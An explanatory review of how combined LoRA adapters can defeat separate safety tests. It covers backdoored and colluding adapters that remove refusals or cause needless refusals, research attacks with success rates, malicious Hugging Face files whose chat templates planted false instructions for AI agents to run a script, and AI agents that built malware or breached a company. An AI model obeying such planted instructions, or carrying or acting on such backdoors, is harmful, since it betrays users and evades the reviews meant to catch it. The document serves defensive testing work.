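# Testing combined LoRA adapters for safety: what has been tried, what a sound test needs and what it costs

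## How adapters are combined, and why safe parts may not make a safe whole

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, changes how a large trained model behaves without retraining all of it. The original model, which may generate text or images, is called the base model, and the changes are stored in a small separate file called a LoRA adapter. Developers make adapters by fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of a particular task or style. People share adapters on public websites, where others download them. Two or more adapters can be applied to the same base model at once, which is called composition.

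If a tester checks two adapters separately on the base model, each test covers a model with only one adapter applied. A user who applies both adapters runs a third model, whose weights neither test covered. How far the two results carry over to this model depends on how each adapter changes the base model and how the user combines them.

### What an adapter contains

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of numbers, its weight matrices. Call one of these matrices W. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every entry of W. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W and trained two thin matrices beside it, B and A, whose product BA has the same shape as W. When an input x reaches the layer, the output h is

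h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

Here r is the rank, the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that scales the update. B is zero when training starts, so a new adapter changes nothing until it is trained. The update is called "low-rank" because BA can change the layer's output in at most r independent directions, out of thousands. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a task needs few directions. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough on GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, where the full rank was 12,288.

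The restriction makes the file small. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16.8 million entries. An update of rank r needs only r times the sum of the two dimensions (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). A rank-16 update therefore takes 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the full matrix. Developers often adapt only some of a model's matrices, which saves more space. With rank 4 and two kinds of matrix adapted, Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each GPT-3 task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

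Multiplying B and A produces a grid the same size as the original weight grid, so even a small adapter file can change all 16.8 million weights.

### Who publishes adapters, and what a user can inspect

Two of the main public sources of ready-made adapters are Civitai, a site for image-model files, and the hub run by the company Hugging Face. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) cites both when noting the growing number of such adapters. Fine-tuning is now cheap enough for individual developers as well as research institutions. Researchers also download shared files. For *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) searched the Hugging Face hub for models compatible with their own fine-tuned versions of T5-base, a text model. They found 427 and tried adding the weight changes from each. These were whole fine-tuned models rather than adapters,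 but the researchers were likewise combining files made by strangers.

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that no institution reviews adapters before people download them, and that hidden behaviour is hard to spot in the weights. Users can easily read an adapter's configuration. *LoRA*, a page of Hugging Face's documentation for its adapter software, describes the main settings: the rank, α, and the layers that the adapter changes. Another setting names extra parts of the model that the developer trained and saved alongside the low-rank matrices, so an adapter may contain more than those matrices. The settings show where an adapter acts and how strongly, but they don't show what it makes the model do or include the training examples.

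vLLM, a program for running language models on servers, can automatically download an adapter from the Hugging Face hub when a request includes its name, according to the manual page *LoRA Adapters*. The page warns that remote downloading is insecure and unfit for production use.

### Serving, loading and merging

A server can hold many adapters without combining any of them. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands from one machine. vLLM applies at most one adapter to each prompt. If a prompt contains both sound and an image, and the operator has registered a default adapter for each, vLLM applies neither. On a server that applies at most one adapter per prompt, testing adapters one at a time matches what users get, unless one of the files is itself a blend made earlier.

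Adapters are combined when several of them act on the same input. People who make images do this routinely, and Hugging Face's *Load LoRAs for inference* presents it as a way to get new and unique pictures. The base weights don't change, and at each layer the software adds the contribution of every active adapter. In Hugging Face's software, one command loads an adapter and another selects which one is active, so a tester can load two adapters and unknowingly run the whole safety test on only one.

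Merging writes an adapter's changes into the base model's weights. The merged model runs as fast as the base model, and anyone who still has the adapter can subtract it. Someone who receives only the merged model has no record of which adapters were merged unless the publisher supplies one.

In the simplest case, loading and merging come to the same sum. Write D₁ and D₂ for the two adapters' full updates, each one its own (α/r)BA. The combined matrix is

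W + c₁D₁ + c₂D₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the merge coefficients, the numbers by which the user multiplies each update before adding it. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025) uses the same form for any number of updates, each with its own coefficient.

Software does not always compute this sum, even under a setting with a name like "linear". AdapterHub's *Merging Adapters*, the manual of another adapter library, gives formulas for two procedures: add up the products BA, or add up the B matrices and the A matrices separately. The second has a side effect. With both coefficients at 1, and leaving the α/r scaling aside, the merged update is

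(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms belong to neither adapter, so testing each adapter separately does not cover them. Hugging Face's library also has both kinds of procedure. In *PEFT welcomes new merging methods*, the variants with "svd" in their names work on the products and the others work on the separate matrices. A tester therefore has to know which procedure the user's software follows.

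### Four merging methods

Merging works because the parts share a base model. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) calls this the most important condition, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly and corresponding parts of the network keep similar functions.

Task arithmetic is the simplest method. Ilharco and colleagues subtract the base model's weights from a fine-tuned model's weights, call the difference a task vector, and add several such vectors to the base model, scaled by a coefficient chosen on held-out data. A task vector can carry a harmful tendency as well as a skill. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, the share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%.

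TIES handles updates that change the same weight in opposite directions. It keeps only the largest changes in each update (the top 20% by default), picks the direction with the larger total change for each weight, and averages the changes in that direction. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) found these conflicts even between two models, and more of them as the number of models grew.

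DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), deletes a random share p of each adapter's changes before merging and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps each layer's expected output the same. Yu, Yu and colleagues could often delete 90% of the changes with little loss of skill. Because the deletion is random, two people who merge the same adapters with the same settings can end up with different weights, so a safety test of one file does not fully cover the other.

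KnOTS was designed specifically for LoRA. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* (2024) reports that LoRA updates for different tasks process the same input less similarly than full fine-tuning updates do, and that they merge worse. KnOTS places the updates side by side, uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to express them in a shared set of directions, and then merges them with a method such as TIES. This raised merging performance by up to 4.3%.

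The researchers who developed these methods judged their merges mainly by how well the combined model did its tasks. A merged model can lose some of the base model's caution and still score well on arithmetic and code, so the task scores would not reveal the loss.

### What a safety test measures

Most safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests. The usual measure is the harmful response rate, the share of harmful test requests that the model answers. Papers on attacks tend to call this the attack success rate (ASR) or harmful score.

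The figure depends on how the tester chooses and words the requests. A static test sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests, each one once, so it is easy to run and to repeat on another model. In an adaptive test, an attacker, human or automated, searches for wording that works on the model being tested. This can find failures that the fixed list misses, but the result also depends on the attacker's skill and patience, so two adaptive tests are comparable only if the attackers put in similar effort.

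A judge, either a person or another model, then decides whether each response is harmful. On the same responses, a judge that counts every reply without an apology as harmful will give a different rate from one that looks for usable instructions. A low rate can also mislead, because a model that refuses everything scores 0%. Li and colleagues treat both refusing too much and refusing too little as drift from the model's original safety behaviour.

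Backdoors are distinct from drift. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a set condition, the trigger, is met. The trigger may be a particular word, a topic or even a language, and the model behaves normally in any test that doesn't include it. When adapters are combined, the trigger can also be the presence of a second adapter, so this composition-triggered behaviour appears only when particular adapters are loaded together. An adaptive test of either adapter alone could run for a month and find nothing, because no wording of a request can supply the missing condition.

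### Why two passes do not make a pass

No one has to plant anything for a combination to fail. Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request whenever an internal refusal score is above zero. The base model has a score of 1.0, a comfortable margin. Each of two ordinary adapters, say one for customer service and one for fiction, removes 0.6 as a by-product of its training. If the effects simply add, the score is 1.0 − 0.6(c₁ + c₂):

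| First coefficient | Second coefficient | Refusal score | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | refuses |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | refuses |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | refuses |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | refuses |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | answers |
| 2 | 0 | −0.2 | answers |

Each adapter passes when tested alone, but the two fail when combined. The separate tests gave no warning because they recorded only that the model refused, so a refusal with a margin of 0.4 looked the same as one with a margin of 1.0. These numbers are invented, but a real harmful response rate loses the same information, since it counts whether each response was harmful and not how close it was to the threshold. The interaction effect is the difference between a combination's harmful response rate and what its separate adapters account for, and estimating it requires testing the combination itself.

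The table also shows how much depends on the coefficients. Averaging the two adapters gives the same result as using either one alone, but adding them at full strength does not, and one adapter at double strength fails on its own. Users do vary the coefficients. An example in Hugging Face's LoRA documentation blends two adapters at 0.7 and 0.3. For TIES and DARE, Hugging Face's *Model merging* suggests starting every adapter at 1.0, notes that larger values typically work better, and sets one adapter to 2.0 in its example. Those methods trim the updates first, so the toy sum doesn't apply to them directly. Still, passing a test at a coefficient of 1 doesn't show that the model would pass at other coefficients.

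A pair of adapters can also look safe when one of them is unsafe. If the second adapter added 0.6 instead of removing it, the pair would look as safe as the base model, but a user who later dropped that adapter would lose its protection.

In a real network, unlike in the cases so far, the effects of combined updates need not simply add, because the network applies nonlinear steps between its matrix multiplications. *Model merging with SVD to tie the Knots* gives a small example. A network with two weights computes w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and both weights start at 0. One update sets w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, which makes the network respond only to positive inputs. The other sets w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, which makes it respond only to negative ones. Adding both updates gives w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2, so the output is zero for every input. This happens even though the two updates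 are at right angles to each other as vectors, which merging researchers have often taken as a sign that updates will not interfere.

Large networks are often closer to additive than this. *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) argues that when two task vectors are added to a model, its internal features are approximately the sum of the features that each vector produces alone. This gives some reason to expect ordinary adapters to combine roughly additively. It is less reassuring for safety, because the refusal score in the table failed even with perfect additivity.

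Testing each adapter separately would be sufficient if the adapters had a stronger property, weight disentanglement. *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as each update changing the model's behaviour only on its own region of inputs, with no overlap between regions. An adapter for database queries and one for poetry might satisfy this on queries and poems. But harmful requests fall in neither region, and both adapters may change how the model responds to them.

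## The attacks that have been described and the incidents on record

Public warnings about LoRA adapters often combine five claims. The first is that a single adapter can carry a backdoor. The second is that the backdoor still works when someone loads that adapter alongside good ones. The third is that ordinary adapters that each look safe alone may accidentally become less safe when combined. The fourth is that someone may deliberately build adapters that each look safe alone but are harmful together. The fifth is that any of this has happened outside a laboratory. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an experiment that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

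### What would count as evidence

A tester can show a backdoor in one adapter using only the base model and that adapter. The harmful behaviour should appear only with the trigger, and the base model alone should not react to the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes reliably producing backdoored adapters by poisoning the training data. Red Hat (2026), a software company, reproduced a backdoored adapter of about 35 megabytes on a small Qwen model, though it only simulated data theft.

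Merging a backdoored adapter with others might disable the backdoor, because the other adapters can change some of the same weights. To show that the backdoor survives, a tester has to combine the backdoored adapter with several clean ones, vary the merge coefficients, and test the same clean adapters without it. *LoRATK*, a paper on shared adapters, reports training a backdoored adapter once and merging it with many task adapters, with both the backdoor and the task skills intact. When Li and colleagues reran the attack, one Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 98–99% to 9–10%. They also used a Llama model that refused only 0–2% of harmful requests before the merge, so the attack had almost no refusals to remove, and a tester who measured only the rate after the merge could not have judged its effect.

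A loss of safety is accidental only if nobody trained the adapters on harmful material or with a hidden aim. That is hard to establish for adapters from a public hub, which rarely come with their training data, so a researcher may prefer to train them from scratch. Either way, the test has four runs: the base model, each adapter alone, and the two adapters together. If one adapter alone already makes the model answer many harmful requests, a bad result for the pair may be due to that adapter rather than the combination.

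Showing that two adapters are harmful only together takes the same four runs and one more check. Each adapter must pass alone and the pair must fail, but this could also happen because the base model's refusals are so weak that any two adapters would break them. To check, the tester can replace each adapter in turn with an ordinary one for the same task. If the model goes back to refusing, the failure depends on that particular pair. The failure could still be accidental, except in laboratory experiments, where the researchers know whether they designed the pair to cause it.

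*Colluding LoRA* (2026) reports this kind of failure in several open-weight models. Promptfoo's *Colluding LoRA Emergent Harm*, an entry in a catalogue of model vulnerabilities, names them as Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B, and records no independent reproduction. A related entry, Promptfoo's *Merging Latent Malice*, covers an attack that used whole models rather than adapters, in which each model keeps its safety training until someone merges it with another.

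Evidence of an attack outside the laboratory requires a publicly available file that was not made for a study. Investigators should publish the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, so that others can examine the same file. They also have to show that the harm comes from the weights and not from code bundled with them. For a pair of adapters, they need the base model, the version of each adapter and the coefficients the user chose for combining them.

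The model's answers alone can't show intent, since two carelessly made adapters could fail in the same way as two made to cause harm. Two files from one account, with descriptions that recommend loading them together, would suggest intent. Promptfoo describes attackers making such recommendations, which would help them find victims but would also leave evidence.

### The published warnings

*LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, includes two attack scenarios that involve adapters. It is part of OWASP's list of security risks for applications built on language models. In one scenario, a compromised supplier provides a vulnerable LoRA adapter, and someone merges it into a model on Hugging Face. In the other, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and alters an adapter intended for a model that runs on users' devices. The altered adapter gives the attacker a hidden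 way into the system.

Both scenarios concern one bad adapter, not ordinary adapters that fail together or adapters built to collude. OWASP labels several other scenarios on the page as real attacks, but not these two. It warns that attackers can exploit model merging to get around reviews, but its ten recommended measures don't include testing adapters in the combination users will run. Several measures concern origin, such as signing files and keeping an inventory of components. A signature can confirm who published an adapter and that nobody has altered it since, but a signed adapter can still weaken refusals when combined with another.

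OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. According to SC Media, its ten categories still include supply-chain risks and data and model poisoning. Cyber Security News gives "adapter compromise" as an example of poisoning in the new edition, whereas the 2025 edition discussed adapters mainly under the supply chain. The new placement suits the threat better in one respect, because poisoning concerns what a model has learned, and a tester has to run the model to find that out.

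The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a note in March 2026 that describes four attack "variants". The Alliance first drafted the note before it had access to the main source, *Colluding LoRA*, so the experiments behind each variant need checking.

In *Colluding LoRA*, the researchers added separate adapter files together linearly, and the harm appeared only in the combination. This is direct evidence that adapters can be built to be harmful together. The Alliance cites *LoRATK* for its third variant, but one of the adapters combined in that experiment carried a backdoor by itself. The experiment therefore shows that a bad adapter's backdoor can still work after a merge, not that two harmless-looking adapters can be harmful together.

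The note also draws a parallel with an attack on federated training, in which many participants train a shared model and send in their updates. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack. Each participant submits the matrices A and B separately, and the system never directly checks their product. The cases are similar in that someone inspects the parts but not the whole. However, A and B are two halves of a single update, and the attack does not involve loading two adapters.

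Two of these three papers tested combined adapters, and only *Colluding LoRA* tested adapters that each looked harmless alone. Listing the three experiments as variants of one attack makes the threat from colluding adapters look better tested than it is.

### Malicious files on Hugging Face in 2026

Security researchers reported several batches of malicious files on Hugging Face in 2026. The best-documented ones did their harm through code or written instructions.

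*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026), written for the security site Malspark, reports the largest search. A 26 November scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. All five used GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. The template can also add text that the user does not see.

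An account called Mir2k published two of the models. Each file had a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. On 26 November the account changed the chat templates so that the models would open every reply with a command that unpacked the hidden program if the user copied and ran it. The two models had 1,488 and 458 downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). People who downloaded them before 26 November have the program but not the template that produces the command.

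This is the reported incident closest to an attack whose parts are harmful only together. Neither the hidden program nor the command that unpacked it would have worked without the other. However, both were in the same file, where a scanner could read them. The timing also matters for testing adapters, because a file that is clean when tested may change a few days later under the same name.

The other three models came from an account called timdedid and had 482 downloads. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction for AI agents to download and run a script. This was in effect a backdoor with a very common trigger, but the attacker wrote it in readable text rather than in the weights.

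By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, as the German site KIberblick reported in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A copy of one malicious file was still available from Ollama, another service for downloading models, where its page showed 173 downloads.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a different campaign, which the software company JFrog reported on 24 November. An AI agent had published a fake Llama model whose settings file pointed to the attacker's own code. If someone loaded the model and allowed it to run code, the attacker's code would steal the passwords and access keys stored on the machine. The agent's own machine was the first to run the code, fourteen seconds after the upload, and the agent's keys became public. Five hours later the same account published a second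 model, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

A model's popularity is a poor guide to whether it is genuine. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, October 2026) describes counterfeit copies of the Qwen2 model that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular contained no neural network. Claw Times reports that the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository posing as OpenAI's. The repository's 244,000 downloads may have been inflated, and most of the 667 accounts that liked it appeared to be automatically generated.

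An attacker could also try to alter files that people already trust, as in OWASP's infiltrated supplier scenario. In July an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems and stole credentials, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Hugging Face said it had seen no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models.

### The search for a malicious adapter

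A search in early December 2026 found no confirmed case of a malicious LoRA adapter in public use, whether harmful alone or in combination. Towards AI makes an unconfirmed claim that a rogue adapter on Hugging Face leaked access keys and user credentials in 2024, but its brief account does not identify the adapter or anyone who examined it. The account also attributes the leak to hidden code, so even if it is accurate, it describes an incident like JFrog's and not harmful behaviour in an adapter's weights.

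In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested poisoned adapters for image models on Civitai and a similar platform, Liblib. Some were meant to slip propaganda into pictures, and others to produce harmful images for anyone with a secret key. The attacks worked nearly every time, and neither platform detected them. The hidden behaviour also survived more than five rounds of merging. This is strong evidence that a bad adapter can persist beside good ones on real platforms. But the researchers made the adapters for a study and reported the weakness to the platforms, so it is not a case of criminal use.

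Chen and colleagues also explain that the platforms missed them because reviewers and automated scanners check visible material, such as preview images, and have no tools for finding malicious behaviour in the weights. Users tend to choose adapters by their previews, descriptions and ratings, and anyone who publishes a backdoored adapter can choose previews that leave out the trigger.

Harmful weights have been published on public hubs. OWASP lists PoisonGPT as an actual attack. Its makers altered a model to spread misinformation and published it on Hugging Face. PoisonGPT was a whole model, not a LoRA adapter, and the article OWASP cites is the makers' own account of how they hid it there.

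Many other publishers remove safeguards openly. Stokel-Walker reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026) that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning their safeguards had been removed. These tags warn users, but they can be lost if someone merges such a model into another and publishes the result without listing the source models. The malicious models in Düzgün's scan were also advertised as uncensored. People downloaded them because they expected few refusals, so a refusal test would not have identified them as malicious.

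Scans for code could not have found a harmful adapter of the kind at issue here. Adapters usually come in the safetensors format, which stores grids of numbers. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader rejects any file with extra bytes beyond its declared contents, so the trick that Mir2k used would fail. But the loader does not check whether the numbers themselves are harmful. A backdoored adapter has the same layout as a harmless one but different values, and the harm appears only when a model uses those values to produce an answer.

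Red Hat points out that people who would scan a program for viruses do not scan a safetensors file. They probably should, but a virus scanner would not detect a backdoored adapter, because the file contains no virus. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a method that makes small changes to a model, without retraining it, so that a trigger causes an agent to carry out an attacker's command.

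Düzgün's tool has the same blind spot. It examines chat templates and hidden bytes, and when it rebuilds an infected file it leaves the weights unchanged, along with any backdoor in them. Five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories is about one in 650,000, which may sound reassuring. The figure says nothing about harmful weights. If a scanner never reads the values, it is equally likely to stay silent whether they are harmful or not:

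P(no alarm | harmful weights) / P(no alarm | harmless weights) = 1

A ratio of 1 means that the scan should not change anyone's estimate of how common harmful adapters are. Other methods do examine an adapter's weights, and CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) announces a two-stage method for detecting backdoored LoRA models before deployment. The more harmful adapters such a method catches, the more informative a scan of the whole hub with it would be.

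Colluding adapters would be even harder to find, because running each one alone would reveal nothing either. The first sign might come when a user loads two adapters and gets an answer that the base model would have refused. The user would have little reason to suspect an attack, because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals.

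## Tests with adapters made to cause harm

Researchers have made their own malicious adapters because they have no confirmed one from public use to study. In some experiments, they combined a component that already had a backdoor with others and checked whether the backdoor still worked. In others, they trained components to look normal alone and cause harm only when combined. This is harder because each component also has to pass the tests that people run on it separately.

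### Backdoors that survive a merge

*LoRATK* describes an attacker who downloads someone else's adapter, merges a backdoored one into it and publishes the result as a single file. People want the file because it makes the model better at some task, and they don't know it is a combination. A tester who examines only this file is examining everything the attacker put in, but will still miss the backdoor unless one of the test requests contains the trigger.

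Several of the same researchers had worked on the idea before in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which put fairly mild backdoors into adapters for Llama 2. When asked about OpenAI, a model with the backdoored coding adapter mentioned Amazon in 85% of its answers, and one with the backdoored maths adapter did so in 92.5%. This never happened with clean adapters.

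LoRATK trained backdoors with three effects. One made the model answer harmful requests, one made its answers negative, and one made it refuse ordinary requests. The paper then merged these backdoors with adapters for commonsense reasoning, medical questions and programming, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

With the simplest merging method, results on Llama varied widely. After a merge with a commonsense adapter, the backdoor for harmful requests worked in 98% of tests that included the trigger, the one that caused needless refusals in 41%, and the one that turned answers negative in 28%. Results also depended on which of the model's weight matrices the adapters changed. Across five common choices of matrices, the average success rate ranged from 34% to 96.5%, with an overall average of 55%.

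The researchers then designed a merging method for the purpose, which raised that average to 96%. On Mistral, the same method reached 83% with the commonsense adapters and over 98% with the medical and programming ones. They ran each experiment only once, so a gap of a few points between two settings may be chance. The gap between 55% and 96% is too large for that, so a tester can't estimate the risk from one way of merging, because a backdoor that often fails under the simplest method may work almost every time under another.

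Refusals seem especially vulnerable. Of the three backdoors, only the one that removed refusals survived the simplest merge nearly intact, and it is also the one that matters most to a safety test.

### What the merge does to the adapter's usefulness

Few people will use or share a backdoored adapter that performs poorly, so the researchers also measured task accuracy. Llama answered 70.4% of questions correctly with no adapter, 87.5% with the clean commonsense adapter and 84.8% with the blend, so a user would have little reason to complain about the blend. Medical accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 65.0% to 62.7%.

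Programming scores fell more. Llama's dropped from 43.7% to 34.9%, even with the improved merging method. On Mistral, the simplest method cut the score from 34.3% to 3.0%, while the backdoor still worked in 96% of triggered tests. Anyone who tried to use that adapter for programming would soon discard it. *LoRATK*'s claim that task skills stay intact fits the question-answering adapters much better than the programming ones.

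The researchers also checked whether someone might set off a backdoor by accident. When a request contained only part of the trigger, the negative answers appeared 4.2% of the time and the needless refusals 3.6%. A tester who used only part of the trigger would therefore usually see normal behaviour.

Another of their experiments is closer to what ordinary users do. They merged one more adapter, designed to make models less toxic, into a finished blend, and the backdoor remained almost as effective as before. The extra adapter wasn't intended as a defence against backdoors, but the result suggests that adding a well-meant adapter to a bad one won't necessarily repair it.

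### Several adapters loaded at once

In *When LoRA Betrays*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of image adapters. They used backdoored adapters, which they call MasqLoRA, made for the Stable Diffusion family of image models. With one of these loaded, a request for a photo of a car produced a car, but a request for a photo of a cool car produced a cat, a dog or a plane, depending on the adapter. They generated 5,000 images from the "cool car" request for each of the three targets and had the model Gemini 2.5 Pro judge what the images showed. The backdoor worked in 99.8% of cases.

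They then loaded up to four modules at once. Success fell slightly, to 96.8% with two, 94.5% with three and 91.6% with four. They also hid backdoors in adapters for artistic styles, whose triggers produced violent, sexual or otherwise disturbing images. The success rate for these backdoors fell from 81.4% to 65.5% with four modules.

All four adapters appear to have had backdoors, since the results table counts the "Number of MasqLoRAs". The experiment therefore measured how much backdoored adapters interfere with each other, not whether one bad adapter survives among three good ones. A standard score for how well an image matches its prompt also fell, from 31.2 to 27.3 for the object adapters and from 30.6 to 23.4 for the style adapters, so a user who stacked four of them might give up on the images before triggering a backdoor.

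*LoRango* (2026) comes closer to testing bad adapters among good ones. It paired image adapters that change the picture only when a user loads both, then added unrelated adapters to see whether the effect would go away. The four effects tested were replacing the main object, changing the overall style, changing materials, and disrupting the scene's structure. The table gives the percentage of images in which the judge, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, detected the hidden effect.

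| Unrelated adapters added to the pair | Object | Style | Material | Scene structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 98 | 99 | 99 |
| 1 | 100 | 94 | 99 | 99 |
| 2 | 99 | 91 | 96 | 97 |
| 4 | 99 | 87 | 95 | 95 |

Each figure comes from 100 images, so differences of a point or two mean little. Loading more adapters did not reliably reduce the harm. With four extra adapters, the style effect weakened, and images moved only 69% as far towards the attacker's target as before, but 87% of them still counted as successes.

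### Adapters that need a particular partner

The main *LoRango* experiment used two image models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL, with 3,000 images for each condition. On SDXL, the hidden effect appeared in 2.8% of images with one adapter loaded, 3.4% with the other and 98.7% with both. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 3.8%, 4.6% and 97.9%. Ordinary versions of the same adapters never produced the effect when loaded one at a time. On SDXL, the rate with both adapters was about 92 percentage points higher than the two separate rates added together.

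To check that the hidden effect requires both matching adapters, the researchers made four pairs and swapped the partners, which gave 12 wrong pairings. They tested each wrong pairing 100 times, and the effect appeared in about six of the 1,200 tests (0.5%). With eight pairs, it appeared in none of the 56 wrong pairings.

This check is demanding because the substitute partners were also altered adapters. The result also means that someone who tests an altered adapter with the wrong companion, even another altered one, will probably see nothing wrong. In the set of eight pairs, though, the adapters distorted images more when the researchers loaded them singly, which would make them somewhat easier to notice.

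Nor did the adapters look perfectly normal alone. A rate of 2.8% is low, but the ordinary version scored zero in 3,000 images. Suppose a tester generates 100 images with the first SDXL adapter. The chance of seeing the hidden effect at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.028)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94%

if the images are independent. The difficulty is recognising it. The researchers knew what they had hidden and could tell their judge what to look for. A tester who doesn't know would see perhaps three odd pictures in a hundred, and image models produce odd pictures anyway.

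The pairs also usually still worked when a user changed the attacker's recommended settings. The researchers varied the image size, the number of generation steps, the strength of the adapters and how closely the model follows the prompt, and the success rate stayed between 81% and 99%. When they moved the pairs to RealVisXL, a different model that accepts SDXL adapters, it stayed between 95% and 100%.

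The highest success rates in both image studies come from harmless substitutions, such as a cat in place of a car. The rates were lower for disturbing content. *LoRango* tested six categories, including gore and self-harm, with each of its four effects, and generated 1,000 images for every combination. The pair succeeded at least 80% of the time in 17 of the 24 combinations. Lyu and colleagues found a similar range for single style adapters, from 75% to 88%. A success rate of 80% is still a serious safety failure, but it is a better estimate of the danger than 98.7%.

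### The direct test on language models

*Colluding LoRA*, by Sihao Ding, is the study that directly tested whether language-model adapters can jointly remove refusals, a question image results can't settle. It first appeared in March 2026 as "A Composite Attack on LLM Safety Alignment" and now has the subtitle "A Compositional Vulnerability in LLM Safety Alignment". Both titles refer to the same study.

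Promptfoo gives an example with two adapters, one for writing style and one for mathematics. The model did the advertised task and refused harmful requests when only one adapter was loaded. With both loaded, it complied with requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections that researchers use to test refusals. The requests needed no special wording.

A test can miss a LoRATK backdoor if it doesn't include the trigger, even when it runs the exact combination of adapters that a user will run. Colluding adapters need no trigger, and once both are loaded, the model fails to refuse harmful requests of all kinds. A short static test should therefore expose them if the tester chooses the right pair, which is the hard part.

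The abstract describes the separate adapters as benign and the success rates of the combination as "high", but gives no figures for either. How convincing the result is depends on those figures, since researchers differ in what they call benign. It also depends on what happens when one of the adapters is paired with an ordinary one. According to the abstract, refusals fail "once a particular set of adapters is loaded". Promptfoo's summary covers each adapter alone and the two together, but mentions no run with a substitute. If the mathematics adapter weakened refusals when combined with any style adapter, the danger would be much wider than collusion, and a tester could find it without knowing the intended partner.

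### How safe the "safe" models were

The most detailed published figures on joint harm in language models come from whole models rather than adapters. An earlier attack on merging, BadMerging (2024), targeted image-recognition models and used a visible patch in the input as its trigger. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TrojanMerge, an attack that needs no trigger. It alters two models so that each should keep refusing harmful requests until someone merges them.

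They tested three model families, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, using the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. In each family, they took two models that could already refuse harmful requests, altered both and merged them. The table gives harmful response rates as percentages.

| Model tested | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| Second model, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
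| Both originals merged | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| First model, altered | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |

When the researchers merged the two altered models, the rate rose to between 71.9% and 85.4%, depending on the family. Merging the originals had done almost no damage, so ordinary merging can't explain the rise.

The claim that the altered models looked safe beforehand is weaker. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the altered models' rates comparable to those of the originals, citing the second Mistral model, whose rate rose from 21.9% to 26.2%. But the rates of the first Llama models rose much more, by a factor of more than eight on Llama 2 and from 1.0% to 23.3% on Llama 3. Out of 50 requests drawn at random from AdvBench, the original Llama 3 model would typically answer one or none, and the altered version about twelve. A tester who ran even that small test on the altered model alone would probably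 have rejected it.

The alterations were much better hidden in the Mistral models, where one rate rose slightly and the other fell. But those models already answered more than a fifth of harmful requests before they were altered. With rates that high, a tester might not notice a change of a few points, and might well have rejected the originals too. None of the three families clearly shows a strongly refusing model that still refused when tested alone after being altered, and failed only after the merge. The second Llama models might, but only if both altered versions stayed close to the originals, since one suspicious model is enough to expose the pair.

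### The merge that is missing

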